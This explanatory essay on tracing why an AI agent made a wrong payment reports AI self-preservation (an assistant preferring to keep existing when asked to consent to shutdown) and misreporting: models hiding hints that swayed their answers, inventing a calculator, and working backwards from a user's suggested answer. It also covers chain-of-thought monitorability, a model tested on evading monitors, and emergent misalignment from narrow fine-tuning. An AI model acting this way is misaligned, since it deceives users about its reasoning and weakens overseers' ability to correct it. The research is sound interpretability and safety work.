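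So for some kinds of reasoning, a small, readable part of the activations appears to carry most of the effect. Outside these tasks, the lens can list words that don't affect the output and miss information that does. The researchers gave Sonnet 4.5 passages in Spanish and replaced "Spanish" with "French" in the J-space. When asked for a famous author in the language of the passage, the model now named Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez. But when asked to continue the passage, it still wrote fluent Spanish. "Spanish" was on the lens's list in both cases but affected only the first answer. In another task, the model had to break lines at a regular width. It put the breaks in roughly the right places, so it was keeping track of the number of characters, yet no number appeared on the list. Anthropic says in its summary that the J-space is not involved in most of what a language model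 does, including fluent speech and the recall of simple facts.

Others have started to use the method. Hugging Face's *J-Space* reproduces a small example on an open model, and *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space* (2026) applies the lens to image and video models. Most of the evidence that J-space directions are causes still comes from Anthropic's experiments on its own models.

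The lens has other limits that would matter to the company with the missing €40,000. It can identify only concepts that are single tokens in the model's vocabulary, and an account number is usually several tokens long. It also lists concepts without showing how they are related, so a list with two suppliers and the word "account" would not reveal which account the model had matched to which supplier. With luck, the engineers might still find the wrong supplier's name near the top of the list just before the error. They could then replace it with the right name and see whether the payment came out correctly. If it did, they would have found a cause inside the network and could test for it in other runs. They would still not know how the wrong name got there, because Gurnee and colleagues have not yet identified what puts a concept into the J-space.

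## Can a model's own account of its reasons serve as the explanation?

The company with the missing €40,000 can ask the agent why it used that account number, even without access to the weights. The agent would give a fluent answer within seconds, but that answer is another output. The model generates it token by token from the text in its context, and nothing guarantees that it reflects the activations that led to the payment.

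The text the model wrote before it paid is a better candidate. Many recent models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. Developers train "reasoning models" to do this at length, usually in a separate passage. Each token a model writes becomes part of its input, so a chain of thought can affect the answer, unlike an explanation written afterwards. But the model may have settled on its answer before it began to write, or relied on something it never mentioned.

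Researchers ask how faithful such text is, meaning how closely the stated reason matches what produced the output. They also ask whether it is monitorable, meaning whether it tells a reader enough to notice when something is wrong, even if it leaves things out.

### Carrying the one

The earlier example of 36 + 59 is a rare case where we can compare a model's account with its workings. Lindsey and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 Haiku for the sum and got 95. When they asked how it had got there, its reply was that it had added 6 and 9 to make 15, carried the 1, and added the tens.

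The attribution graph contains no carrying procedure. The model combines a rough estimate of the sum, about 92, with a separately computed last digit, 5, to reach 95.

The method Haiku describes is arithmetically correct, but nothing in training forced the model's explanations to match how it adds. Lindsey and colleagues suggest that it learned to explain addition by imitating explanations in its training text, and learned to add separately.

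That account came after the answer, but the same researchers found similar trouble in chains of thought. When Haiku was asked for the square root of 0.64, the graph showed it computing the root of 64, as its text implied. It cannot work out the cosine of 23,423 in the same way. In one run it wrote that it had used a calculator, though it had none, and the graph showed no sign of a real calculation. In another, the next step was to multiply the cosine by 5, and the user had suggested that the final answer was 4. Haiku gave the cosine as 0.8, which is 4 divided by 5. When the user suggested other answers, it gave other cosines. Its written steps went from the cosine to the answer, but it had apparently worked backwards from the suggested answer.

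### Planting a hint

Attribution graphs are too slow to check thousands of chains of thought, but hint experiments need only inputs and outputs. A researcher asks a model a multiple-choice question, then asks it again with a hint that points to a wrong option. If the model switches to that option, then by the counterfactual test the hint was probably the cause. The researcher then checks whether the hint appears in the chain of thought as a reason for the answer.

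Young (2026) recounts the history of the method in *Lie to Me*. In 2023 Turpin and colleagues put biasing features into prompts, such as an answer from a supposed expert, and found that these changed the models' answers without appearing in their chains of thought. In 2025 Chen and colleagues at Anthropic tested reasoning models with six kinds of hint. Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hints that had influenced it in about 25 per cent of cases, and DeepSeek-R1 in about 39 per cent. The unfaithful chains of thought tended to be longer than the faithful ones. When Chen and colleagues rewarded models in training for exploiting hints, the models did so more often but mentioned it less than 2 per cent of the time.

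Young repeated the experiment on 12 reasoning models with public weights, using 498 questions from two standard tests of academic knowledge. Five of the hints consisted of added text. The sixth reordered the options, but it changed so few answers that Young left it out of the main comparison. The measure is

faithfulness rate = influenced answers whose reasoning acknowledges the hint / all influenced answers

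With the five text hints, the models switched to the suggested wrong answer 10,276 times, in about a third of the runs. They acknowledged the hint in 7,161 of these cases (69.7 per cent). Rates for individual models ranged from 39.7 per cent for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9 per cent for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. The number of weights a model used per token barely predicted its rate.

Much of the large apparent gain in models' faithfulness between 2025 and 2026 could come from differences between the tests. DeepSeek-R1, the only model in both studies, scored 39 per cent in the earlier test and 74.8 per cent in Young's. Young suggests that the new hints were more explicit, that the judge applied a broader definition, and that the model itself may have been updated.

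Comparisons within Young's study are safer. The newer DeepSeek model did better than R1, and Qwen3.5-27B scored 68.3 per cent against 56.3 per cent for QwQ-32B, an older model from the same family. That is some evidence of improvement, though from only two model families. Commercial models are harder to judge because many now show outsiders only a summary of their reasoning. Newer Claude models still follow wrong hints, but less often than their predecessors did. When OpenAI's GPT-5.6 models follow a hint, they seem to mention it less often than GPT-5 did.

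### What counts as admitting it

Young scored the same cases in two ways. In the main method, another model, Claude Sonnet 4, judged whether the reasoning depended on the hint rather than merely mentioning it. The other method used a pipeline that first searched for phrases such as "the professor believes" and counted any match as an acknowledgement. A panel of three models then judged the cases with no match. The pipeline's overall acknowledgement rate was 82.6 per cent, and the two methods differed much more for some hints than they did overall.

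| Content of the hint | Sonnet judge | Phrase search and panel |
|---|---|---|
| The model chose this answer in an earlier conversation | 35.5% | 68.6% |
| A Stanford professor believes this is the answer | 53.9% | 97.3% |
| Tags attached to the question contain this answer | 69.9% | 60.4% |
| The automated grader expects this answer | 77.7% | 80.6% |
| Unauthorised access to the answer key revealed this answer | 79.4% | 88.4% |

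In the professor's row, models nearly always mentioned the professor, but in many cases the judge did not classify the written argument as relying on the professor's opinion. A chain of thought might note the opinion, go through the chemistry, and arrive at the professor's answer as if by chemistry alone. The mention is enough to show an investigator where to look, but not to explain the answer, because the text presents the chemistry as the reason. Young did not check either method against human labels, so nobody knows which is more accurate.

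On both measures, models acknowledged the stolen answer key more often than their own supposed earlier answer. Young also cites Cornish and Rogers, who gave DeepSeek-R1 logic puzzles and found that it reported 94.6 per cent of harmful hints but fewer than 2 per cent of helpful ones. This pattern makes a model's stated reasoning more useful for detecting blatant misconduct than for explaining the purchasing company's error. The company's agent probably picked up the wrong number from an innocent-looking lookup earlier in the day, and that kind of influence may well be among the least likely to appear in the reasoning.

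The faithfulness rate also measures only whether a model mentions the hints that changed its answer. It leaves out cases where a model cites something that made no difference, as Haiku did with the carried 1, so a model could score 100 per cent and still invent reasons whenever no hint was present.

Models can also give unfaithful reasoning when no artificial hint has been planted. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) examined their answers to standard benchmark questions. One sign of unfaithfulness is a model giving the same answer to two opposite questions, with a different argument for each. A model that says yes both to "Is this river longer than that one?" and to the reverse question can't have based both answers on the rivers' lengths. Reasoning models were more faithful than others in this study, but not entirely faithful.

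### The reasoning and the answer

People who use a model often see only its final answer, which can be less informative than its reasoning. In *Why Models Know But Don't Say*, Young (2026) took 10,506 cases where a model had followed a hint and searched the reasoning and the final answer separately for words related to that hint.

| | Answer mentions the hint | Answer omits it |
|---|---|---|
| **Reasoning mentions the hint** | 32.4% | 55.4% |
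| **Reasoning omits it** | 0.5% | 11.8% |

In one extreme example, OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B used such words in its reasoning in 93 per cent of cases but never in its answers. A company that stores only its agents' final messages would therefore lose much of the evidence in their reasoning.

The figures are rough because the keywords included "source", "pattern" and "consistent", which could easily appear in long reasoning unrelated to a hint. The search may therefore overstate how often the reasoning mentions a hint. An omission from the answer also need not be deceptive, since a short answer has little room to describe how it was reached. Young proposes that the gap is a by-product of training that rewards correct answers, not intentional deception.

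### Can a model observe its own activations?

Research on what models write about their reasons is separate from research on whether they have any access to their internal states. Asking a model about those states is not a sufficient test, because it has learned from human writing how people describe introspection. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Lindsey (2026) instead planted a known concept in a model's activations and tested whether the model could detect it.

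To find the pattern for "dust", for example, Lindsey recorded the model's activations on the prompt "Tell me about dust" and subtracted the average for other words. Lindsey then added this pattern to the residual stream while asking the model whether it detected an injected thought. To succeed, the model had to say yes, name the concept, and report the injection before writing the word. Otherwise it could have inferred the answer from its own output, as an outsider might.

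Claude Opus 4.1 succeeded in about 20 per cent of trials at the best layer and injection strength, and the production models gave no false alarms in 100 trials without an injection. In one failed trial, where the injected concept was "ocean", the model denied detecting anything but added that the ocean remained calm.

These rates make a yes much more informative than a no. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) uses a version of the test in which half the trials contain an injection. Suppose a model reports 20 per cent of the injections and never gives a false alarm. If it reports one, there was one. If it reports nothing, the probability of an injection falls only from 50 per cent to

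(0.5 × 0.8) / (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 1) ≈ 44 per cent

So the model's silence provides almost no evidence. Even when the model correctly answered yes, Lindsey could confirm only that it had detected the injection and named the concept. Its descriptions of how the thought felt could not be confirmed and may be embellishment.

Another of Lindsey's experiments comes closer to an investigator's question of whether the model meant to do what it did. Lindsey inserted the word "bread" into a model's reply, where it made no sense, and the model later called it an accident. When Lindsey also injected the concept of bread into the activations from before the reply, the model accepted the word as its own. Its account of its intentions evidently drew on its earlier activations, so it was not purely invented. But the account was wrong, because Lindsey had supplied both the word and the apparent intention.

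Later work suggests that prompts strongly affect these reports. Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues (2026), in *Latent Introspection*, tested a Qwen model with 32 billion weights, which by default denied that anyone had injected a concept. After it received a document arguing that AI introspection is possible, its detection rate rose from 0.3 to 39.9 per cent, while false alarms rose by only 0.6 per cent. Clear signs of the injection appeared inside the network even when the model denied it, but weakened in the final layers.

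Noticing a planted word is much simpler than explaining a choice. None of these experiments required a model to explain why it had chosen one account number over another, and Lindsey emphasises that models still usually fail at introspection.

### When a model has to write its reasoning down

A serious objection to the hint experiments is that their tasks don't require the model to write anything down. An ordinary language model passes each token through a fixed number of layers, so it can do only a limited number of sequential steps before it produces the next token. A task that needs more steps requires somewhere to store intermediate results, and the model's own text is the main place available. Copying a professor's answer takes hardly any steps, but planning a long series of payments may take many, so much of the reasoning behind such a plan should appear in the text.

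*Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025) distinguishes a model's propensity to write out its reasoning from the necessity of doing so. It criticises faithfulness tests for mixing the two up and mostly using simple questions. If that is right, a low score in a hint experiment is weak evidence about how much a reader could learn from the reasoning behind a difficult task. Young cites Baker and colleagues and the evaluation organisation METR, who argued in 2025 that chains of thought can be informative for a monitor even when they are unfaithful. Similarly, a fraud investigator can learn from emails without assuming that they record everything the sender thought.

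Emmons, Zimmermann and colleagues at Google DeepMind tried to measure this usefulness directly in *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025). They had a language model score chains of thought for legibility, meaning whether a person can follow them, and coverage, meaning whether they contain all the reasoning a person would need to reach the same output. On hard benchmarks, chains of thought from several leading models scored highly on both. The result supports the reply, but coverage shows only that the written reasoning would be enough to reach the answer, not that the model used it. Haiku's account of carrying the one would have scored perfectly on coverage. Emmons and colleagues also warn that their method measures models' default behaviour and does not replace tests of models that try to evade a monitor.

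According to Young, a 2025 OpenAI study by Guan and colleagues found that monitorability varied significantly between model families. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026 and acknowledged in its *Safety overview* (2026) that the model was less monitorable than GPT-5.6 Sol. The model's system card calls this a "substantial decrease", as quoted in The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model*. Gizmodo pointed out that OpenAI researchers, including chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, had co-written the 2025 paper that called this kind of monitoring valuable but fragile.

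OpenAI says its findings come largely from tests in which it instructed the model to evade monitoring, and that Astra was less likely overall than its predecessor to violate safety and security restrictions. The findings therefore don't show that Astra's ordinary reasoning is misleading, but they weaken any assurance based on the reasoning alone. OpenAI concludes that developers need ways to audit models beyond the chain of thought.

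The argument from necessity still holds, but it applies to fewer tasks if models can do more without writing, which depends on architecture as well as skill. Astra reportedly uses looped Transformers, which send activations through the same layers repeatedly and so allow more steps before each token. According to Fortune (2026), several safety experts worried less about Astra itself than about the precedent, since other companies might take the technique further until nobody could read a model's reasoning. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, urged Pachocki to lead work on an industry standard for monitorability.

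### A reason as a lead

An investigator does best to treat a stated reason as a lead. Suppose the purchasing agent wrote in its chain of thought that the supplier had emailed new bank details. Staff now know that the email probably reached the model and that its contents entered the reasoning. They still have to rerun the task without the email to learn whether it caused the payment to be redirected, but the chain of thought may have saved them from testing fifty other documents first.

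If the chain of thought doesn't mention the email, they should still test whether it had an influence. In Young's main measurement, about three in ten influenced answers came without any mention of the influence. The share was nearly two thirds for the hint about the model's own earlier answer. An explanation that the agent gives only after the payment deserves even less weight, because it could not have affected what the agent did.

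IBM's *Unexplainable output risk for AI* gives the same warning about wrong explanations and over-trust as the entry on agents' actions. Elsewhere in the atlas, IBM describes over-reliance as accepting a model's output when it is likely to be wrong. The addition example suggests why language models' explanations can so easily lead to over-reliance. People usually judge an explanation by whether it makes sense, and a model trained on human explanations is good at producing ones that do, whether or not they describe what happened inside it. *Beware of “Explanations” of AI* (2025) lists wrong decisions among the harms that poor explanations can cause.

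In the invoice case, the agent might say that it confused two suppliers with similar names. The finance manager would believe this, rename one of the suppliers in the database and end the investigation. But if the real cause was the lookup earlier that day, the agent could make the same mistake the next time its input contains a stray account number.

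## Can an output be traced to its training data?

The purchasing agent's model acquired its tendencies in training, so the company that sells it might want to know which documents made it likely to confuse two suppliers. Training-data attribution is the attempt to estimate which training examples changed a given output, and by how much. This is a causal question, and it starts with how the output would differ if the developers had left one example out.

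For an example *z* in a dataset *D*, and a measurable result such as the probability of the wrong account number:

influence of *z* = (probability after training on *D*) − (probability after training on *D* without *z*)

The obvious way to measure how a training example affected an output is leave-one-out retraining, which means deleting the example, training the model again and comparing the outputs. But nobody knows in advance which example to delete, so every one would have to be tested. The model studied in *Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining* (Chang, Rajagopal and colleagues, 2024) was trained on 365 million passages of web text. If each retraining took a day, testing them all would take about a million years. *Revisiting Data Attribution for Influence Functions* (2025) describes the procedure as typically infeasible, so researchers estimate its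 result without retraining.

### The influence function

The best-known estimate comes from robust statistics, and Koh and Liang (2017), in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*, applied it to modern machine learning. Let *L*(*z*, θ) be the loss, a measure of how badly a model with weights θ predicts the example *z*. Training on *n* examples looks for the weights with the lowest average loss. Now give one example a little extra importance, ε:

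θ(ε) = the weights that minimise (1/*n*) Σᵢ *L*(*z*ᵢ, θ) + ε *L*(*z*, θ)

With ε = 0, this is ordinary training. With ε = −1/*n*, the extra term cancels *z*'s existing term in the sum, which removes the example from training. If we know how fast the weights change as ε moves away from zero, we can estimate their values at ε = −1/*n*.

At a minimum, the slope is zero in every direction:

(1/*n*) Σᵢ ∇*L*(*z*ᵢ, θ(ε)) + ε ∇*L*(*z*, θ(ε)) = 0

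Here ∇*L* is the gradient, a list with one slope for each weight. The left-hand side has to stay at zero as ε changes, so its derivative with respect to ε is also zero. At ε = 0 this gives:

*H* · dθ/dε + ∇*L*(*z*, θ) = 0, and so dθ/dε = −*H*⁻¹ ∇*L*(*z*, θ)

*H* is the Hessian, a table of how much each slope of the average loss changes when each weight changes. The last steps are to multiply by −1/*n*, for removal, and by the sensitivity of the output *f* to each weight:

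change in *f* after removing *z* ≈ (1/*n*) ∇*f*(θ)ᵀ *H*⁻¹ ∇*L*(*z*, θ)

Roughly, the gradient measures how much the loss on the example changes when the weights change slightly, and the Hessian measures how sharply the loss on the rest of the data rises as the weights shift after the example is removed. An example the model predicts badly has a large gradient, which is why outliers can have a lot of influence.

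### Leaving out the number 12

An average is about the simplest model there is. It has one weight, θ, and the mean of a set of numbers is the θ that minimises the average of ½(θ − *x*)². For the values 2, 4 and 12, the mean is 6. The gradient for the value 12 is 6 − 12 = −6, and the Hessian is 1, so the estimated effect of removing it is

(6 − 12) / 3 = −2

The mean of 2 and 4 is 3, so the actual change is −3. The estimate is a third too small because it assumes the mean is as hard to shift with two values left as it was with the full set.

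Removing a value *x* from a set of *n* numbers with mean θ changes the mean by exactly (θ − *x*)/(*n* − 1). The estimate is (θ − *x*)/*n*, which falls short of the exact change by a fraction 1/*n*. For example, removing a 12 from ten values with a mean of 6 changes the mean by −0.67, while the estimate is −0.60. With a thousand values, the shortfall is 0.1 per cent.

The error returns when we remove many examples at once. If we take out half the values, the estimate is only half the true change, however large the dataset. *On Second-Order Group Influence Functions for Black-Box Predictions* (Basu, You and Feizi, 2019) identified this weakness and proposed a correction that improved the estimates for linear models. The weakness matters for language models because a fact usually appears in many of their training documents, and removing one of them may change nothing.

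### From averages to language models

Koh and Liang compared their estimates with actual retraining on a standard set of handwritten digit images. For a simple classifier, the predicted and actual effects of removing each of the 500 most influential images matched closely. Some effects were hard to guess by looking at the images. For example, one image of a 7 made the model less likely to recognise another 7, apparently because the model represented the two very differently.

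The derivation assumes that the loss has a single minimum and that training reached it. Neither is true of a large neural network. Many settings of its weights are equally good, and training usually stops before the weights settle. The Hessian is also far too large to store, with about 2.7 × 10²¹ entries for a model with 52 billion weights.

In *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (2023), Grosse, Bae and colleagues nevertheless applied the method to models of that size at Anthropic. They treated the network's layers as independent and approximated each layer's part of the Hessian with two much smaller tables. They also left out the attention layers and searched only a fraction of the training text.

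Grosse and colleagues also changed what they estimate, because earlier work had found that influence functions for neural networks match real retraining poorly. Their estimates approximate a smaller adjustment, which nudges the finished model towards an example while keeping its weights and predictions close to what they were. The researchers expect this to miss large reorganisations during training, such as the formation of a complex circuit.

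In one example, a user asks an AI assistant to consent to being shut down, and it replies that it would prefer to continue existing. For a model with 810 million weights, the 20 most influential training passages all shared short strings of words with the exchange, such as "continue existing", including one passage about Anglican bishops in the American colonies. For a model with 52 billion weights, the top passages shared few words with the exchange but were similar in meaning. The first was a science-fiction scene in which a computer named Hal is sorry that its crew is leaving, and the second described a man close to death in a desert.

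Grosse and colleagues conclude that such role-play comes from imitation rather than sophisticated planning. This is plausible, but the reply came from a fine-tuned assistant, and the calculations covered only the model before fine-tuning (further training on a smaller dataset).

Two of their other findings make it harder to name a source. Influence was usually spread over many passages, so even the most influential one may have contributed little. Word order also had a surprisingly large effect. A passage had significant influence only if the phrases related to the prompt came before those related to the answer. A document stating that Austin is the capital of Texas might therefore have almost no influence on how a model completes "the capital of Texas is".

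### The passage that states the fact

Most people who ask where a model learned something expect to see a document that states it. Chang and colleagues tested whether such documents are also the ones that influence the model. Their method, TrackStar, builds on an earlier one called TRAK, which shrinks gradients by randomly projecting them onto far fewer dimensions. TrackStar reduces each passage's gradient from billions of numbers to 65,536. The index for all 365 million passages still takes up 87 terabytes, but researchers can reuse it for any number of queries.

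Researchers took 5,415 facts, such as the country where a college is located, and used each of several methods to pick ten sentences per fact from 19.6 million Wikipedia sentences. To measure a sentence's influence, they trained a model with 8 billion weights on that sentence for one extra step and checked how much the probability of the correct answer changed.

| How the sentences were chosen | Facts with a supporting sentence in the top ten | Average change in probability |
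|---|---|---|
| Sentences known to state the fact | all | +0.52% |
| BM25, a keyword search | 77.3% | +0.41% |
| Gecko, a search by meaning | 79.4% | +0.31% |
| TRAK | 0.1% | −0.02% |
| TrackStar | 49.6% | +0.90% |

Ordinary search engines were much better than TrackStar at finding sentences that state a fact. But the passages TrackStar selected affected the model's answer more than even sentences known to state the fact. When Chang and colleagues repeated the test on the model's own training text, TrackStar's passages raised the probability of the answer by 2.11 per cent, while passages found by keyword search raised it by 0.83 per cent.

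Some of the influential passages give plausible grounds for a guess. For the fact that Alemayehu Shumye died in Addis Ababa, the top passage was about an American professor called Alemayehu Mariam. The model may have inferred a country from the first name and then guessed its capital. Other passages look like noise. The top passage for Cadillac's origin in Detroit was an advertisement for a comics podcast. Larger models and models with more training relied more on passages that state the fact.

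The test has two weaknesses. An extra training step shows which texts would still change the finished model, and these may differ from the texts that taught it the fact. A model that learned early on that Munich is in Germany has little left to gain from another sentence saying so, a kind of saturation that Chang and colleagues mention. The test also favors gradient-based methods, since a training step follows a gradient. The safest reading is that stating a fact and influencing an answer are different properties, though how much they differ in a real training run is less certain.

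TRAK's poor result suggests that small benchmarks can make a method look better than it is. When Chang and colleagues gave it only 300 irrelevant sentences to sort through per fact, it scored 0.401 on a ranking measure with a maximum of 1. With all 19.6 million, it scored 0.001. In *Do Influence Functions Work on Large Language Models?*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2024) found that influence functions performed poorly on language models in most of their tests, partly because a change in a model's weights may not produce a corresponding change in its behaviour. If they are right about that, better approximations won't be enough to make influence functions reliable.

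### Searching for matching text

Searching the training data for the model's words takes much less computation. *OLMoTrace* (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025) describes a tool that does this for OLMo, a family of models whose training data the Allen Institute for AI has published. For an answer of average length, the tool searches 4.6 trillion tokens in about 4.5 seconds.

The search is fast because the index is sorted. It has an entry for the text starting at each position in the training data, and the entries are in alphabetical order, so looking up a phrase is like looking up a word in a dictionary. The program finds the longest matches for each part of the answer, keeps those made of the least common words, and retrieves up to ten documents for each. For example, when OLMo wrote that "the space needle was built for the 1962 World Fair", a user could open a training document with the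 same words and check where it came from.

Liu and colleagues warn against treating a match as a cause of the output or as evidence for it. The model might have written the same words without that document, and a document can influence an output without sharing a phrase with it. A match is stronger evidence that the output came from the training data when the string is rarer. Thousands of writers could produce the sentence about the Space Needle independently, but a long account number is very unlikely to match by chance.

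Matches also tend to occur in parts of the output that matter less to an investigator. *One Model, Many Morals* (2025) used the tool on moral judgements by a 32-billion-weight OLMo model. Of the matching text, 86 per cent was in the model's reasoning and only about 1 per cent was in its decision.

Small edits can make the search fail. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) tested whether tools could find the source of code after its variables had been renamed. OLMoTrace did better than a rival tool on snippets of 7 tokens, which rarely contain a renamed variable. On snippets of more than 15 tokens, it scored about 30 to 45 percentage points lower than the rival on a ranking measure, because every new name interrupts the match.

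### Training twice on the same data

Even perfect leave-one-out retraining can't always show whether a document caused an output, because training involves chance. Developers normally start from random weights and present the examples in random order, and a number called a seed determines these random choices. Two runs on the same data with different seeds can produce models that behave differently. If a model retrained without a certain document stops making an error, the cause may be the missing document or the new seed.

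Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues argue in *Distributional Training Data Attribution* (2025) that attribution should therefore compare whole distributions of models. Suppose that 30 per cent of models trained with a document mix up two suppliers, compared with 28 per cent of models trained without it. By the usual statistical standards, a developer would need about 8,000 training runs of each kind to detect that difference reliably. This is why Mlodozeniec and colleagues call leave-one-out "just noisy" and don't accept its poor results as proof that influence functions fail.

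Looking at the distribution of predictions across training runs can also reveal influence that the average doesn't show. In one small experiment, removing a certain training point barely changed the average prediction but made predictions vary much more between runs.

They also defend influence functions against the objection about minima by proving that, under weaker assumptions than the original ones, the formula approximates the result of following an example's effect through every step of a long training run. On a small task, predicting the strength of concrete, the two calculations had a correlation of about 90 per cent. It is not yet clear whether this holds for language models, whose training often stops well before their parameters settle.

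The seller of the purchasing agent's model has one model from one training run, so at best it could say that a document makes this kind of error more likely in models trained this way. It could hardly say that this particular model would have paid the right supplier without that document.

### Owls in a list of numbers

Most attempts at attribution assume that a person will recognise the training data that caused an output on seeing it, but nobody would have done so in an experiment on "subliminal learning" that Alex Cloud and colleagues published in 2025. They told a "teacher" model that it loved owls and had it continue sequences of numbers. A filter removed everything except the numbers. They then fine-tuned a "student", a fresh copy of the same original model, on the sequences and asked it for its favourite animal. Particle.news' *Nature Study Finds ‘Subliminal Learning’ Lets LLMs Inherit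 Hidden Traits* reports that students named owls more than 60 per cent of the time, against a baseline of about 12 per cent.

The effect depended on the two models sharing an origin, such as a GPT-4.1 teacher with a GPT-4.1 student. In its notice of the 2026 *Nature* version, Nature Asia adds that the mechanism was unclear and that the traits studied, such as favourite animals and trees, were simple.

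One hypothesis is that tokens are entangled inside a model, so that raising the probability of "owl" also raises the probability of certain numbers. A student with the same weights would have the same entanglements, so learning the numbers would also raise the probability of "owl". Another group trained the student without the tokens on which the teacher and student would have differed, and the effect disappeared. This is fairly good evidence that the signal is in those tokens.

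Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, who describe both results, think the effect is fragile. LoRA is a cheap kind of fine-tuning that freezes the original weights and trains only a small addition to them:

*W* = *W*₀ + (α/*r*) *BA*

*W*₀ is a table of original weights, α sets the size of the addition, and *B* and *A* are two narrow tables whose width, the rank *r*, limits how complicated the addition can be. Nief and colleagues trained Qwen models on numbers from a teacher model with a preference for wolves. At rank 32, the share of answers that mentioned wolves rose from 8.9 to 50.4 per cent. The share was lower at smaller and larger ranks. When they trained all the weights in the ordinary way, the preference did not transfer for any animal they tried.

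The context mattered just as much. The 50.4 per cent came from tests that began with the same standard instruction as the training, "You are Qwen, created by Alibaba Cloud". Without it, the share was 12.9 per cent. When Nief and colleagues switched off LoRA's addition only at the word "Qwen", most of the effect disappeared. The preference evidently came from the numbers, but its appearance depended on a particular word in the prompt.

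Other replications are mixed. *Subliminal Steering* (2026) found meaningful transfer from a prompted teacher in only one of four models, and none for a complex belief such as "AI is superior to humans". But *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) cites work in which a trait passed between different models when the teacher answered a broad range of questions. *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (2026) calls this variant phantom transfer, in which the teacher follows ordinary instructions instead of continuing numbers. So a common origin seems to make transfer much more reliable without always being necessary.

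Searching for matching text would be useless here, because the training data never mention owls. An influence function might correctly rank the number sequences as most influential, but a person would see only a list of numbers and could easily think the method had malfunctioned.

### From insecure code to bad advice

In the other case, people can read the data but still wouldn't suspect it. Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of code with security flaws, according to Scimex's *EXPERT REACTION*. The model then behaved badly in conversations unrelated to code, an effect they call emergent misalignment. According to Nature Asia, they suggest that training a model to behave badly in one task reinforces such behaviour in general, but they don't know how it spreads from task to task.

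Other narrow training data can have the same effect as insecure code. *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) tested models trained on bad medical, financial or sports advice. On 168 prompts outside those subjects, the models gave misaligned answers 26.8, 34.5 and 27.3 per cent of the time, respectively. *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment* (2026) cites a study that used similar advice and found the effect in Qwen, Llama and Gemma models. Even a rank-1 LoRA adapter, the smallest possible, could produce it.

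Results for insecure code itself are less consistent. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) compared training on insecure and secure code in 12 open models, using two seeds for nearly all of them. Only two models, DeepSeek-V3.1 and Qwen3-235B, showed the effect clearly with both seeds. In three others, it was statistically significant with one seed but not the other, so a single training run could have led to either conclusion about the same 6,000 examples.

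The original model also contributes. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) found that a model's activations on particular questions before narrow training could be used to predict how well aligned its answers to those questions would be afterwards. The insecure code may therefore bring out tendencies from the model's earlier training. If so, both sets of data are causes, and a list that covers only the fine-tuning data is incomplete.

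Attribution to single examples also works badly here because removing any one of the 6,000 pieces of code would probably change almost nothing, although removing all of them would prevent the effect, as with the inputs of the OR gate. Betley and colleagues could identify the cause because they had chosen the data and could compare models with and without it. A developer who trains a model on a mix of hundreds of datasets and then finds that it behaves badly has to guess which groups of data to remove.

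### When the data are secret

Every method so far needs the training data, and influence functions also need the weights. The Allen Institute publishes both for OLMo. Most sellers of commercial models publish neither, so outsiders can't use these methods on those models. Liu and colleagues point out that OLMoTrace would work for any model whose provider has the full training data, so a provider could offer such a search to its customers.

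Secrecy also hinders research. OpenAI doesn't disclose how it fine-tunes models for its customers, so Nief and colleagues couldn't determine whether LoRA explains the original owl result. They studied open models instead.

IBM's atlas lists "Inaccessible training data" and "Untraceable attribution" as separate risks, and either can occur without the other. The number sequences in the owl experiment were fully accessible, but reading them would not have revealed where the preference came from. With a closed model, the source might be a single document that anyone would recognise as the source, but outsiders would have no way to find it without access to the training data.

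The purchasing company is in a slightly better position if it fine-tuned the agent's model on its own past invoices, because it has that part of the training data and can afford to repeat the fine-tuning. Staff could leave out one supplier's invoices, train several times with different seeds, and see whether the error becomes less common. They would have to ask the seller about everything the model learned before fine-tuning, and they couldn't check the answer.

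## Where does the trail break when an agent acts?

So far, a single agent has handled the misdirected €40,000. When a company divides the work among several agents, there are more steps between the request and the payment. Suppose the finance manager asks a coordinating agent to clear the week's invoices, and it passes the supplier payments to a payment agent. The payment agent loads a skill written by an outside developer. A skill is a package of instructions and code for one kind of job. This one calls a payment tool, which sends an order to the bank.

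Each of these parties may keep a good record of its own work, but the trail tends to break between them. A handoff includes what the next step needs and leaves out much of what an investigator would later want.

### From the manager to the bank

The manager's intention is lost first. The manager writes, "Pay everything due this week, but check anything odd with me." The coordinating agent turns this into "Pay the attached invoices by Friday", which is accurate but omits the condition about checking. The payment agent never receives that condition, so it can pay an odd invoice without disregarding any instruction it was given.

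*Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, gives a similar example. A contractor asks a company chatbot for a flight to Sydney and a hotel near a conference. The chatbot passes the request on in plain text, and the booking agent fills the gaps by assuming a typical traveller, an executive leaving from head office. The contractor gets a business-class ticket from the wrong airport, although the chatbot's message contained no false statement. Reid and colleagues recommend forms with fixed fields, so that an empty field for the departure airport makes the booking agent stop and ask. This works for details the designers foresaw, but an instruction such as "Check anything odd with me" has no obvious field.

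The second loss is context. A model can take in only so much text at once, so software often replaces the older part of a long task with a summary. Suppose the coordinating agent's summary includes the line "Supplier has confirmed new bank details" but omits that the confirmation came from the same email that announced the details. The payment agent can't tell from the summary where the confirmation came from, and neither can an investigator if the software saved only the summary.

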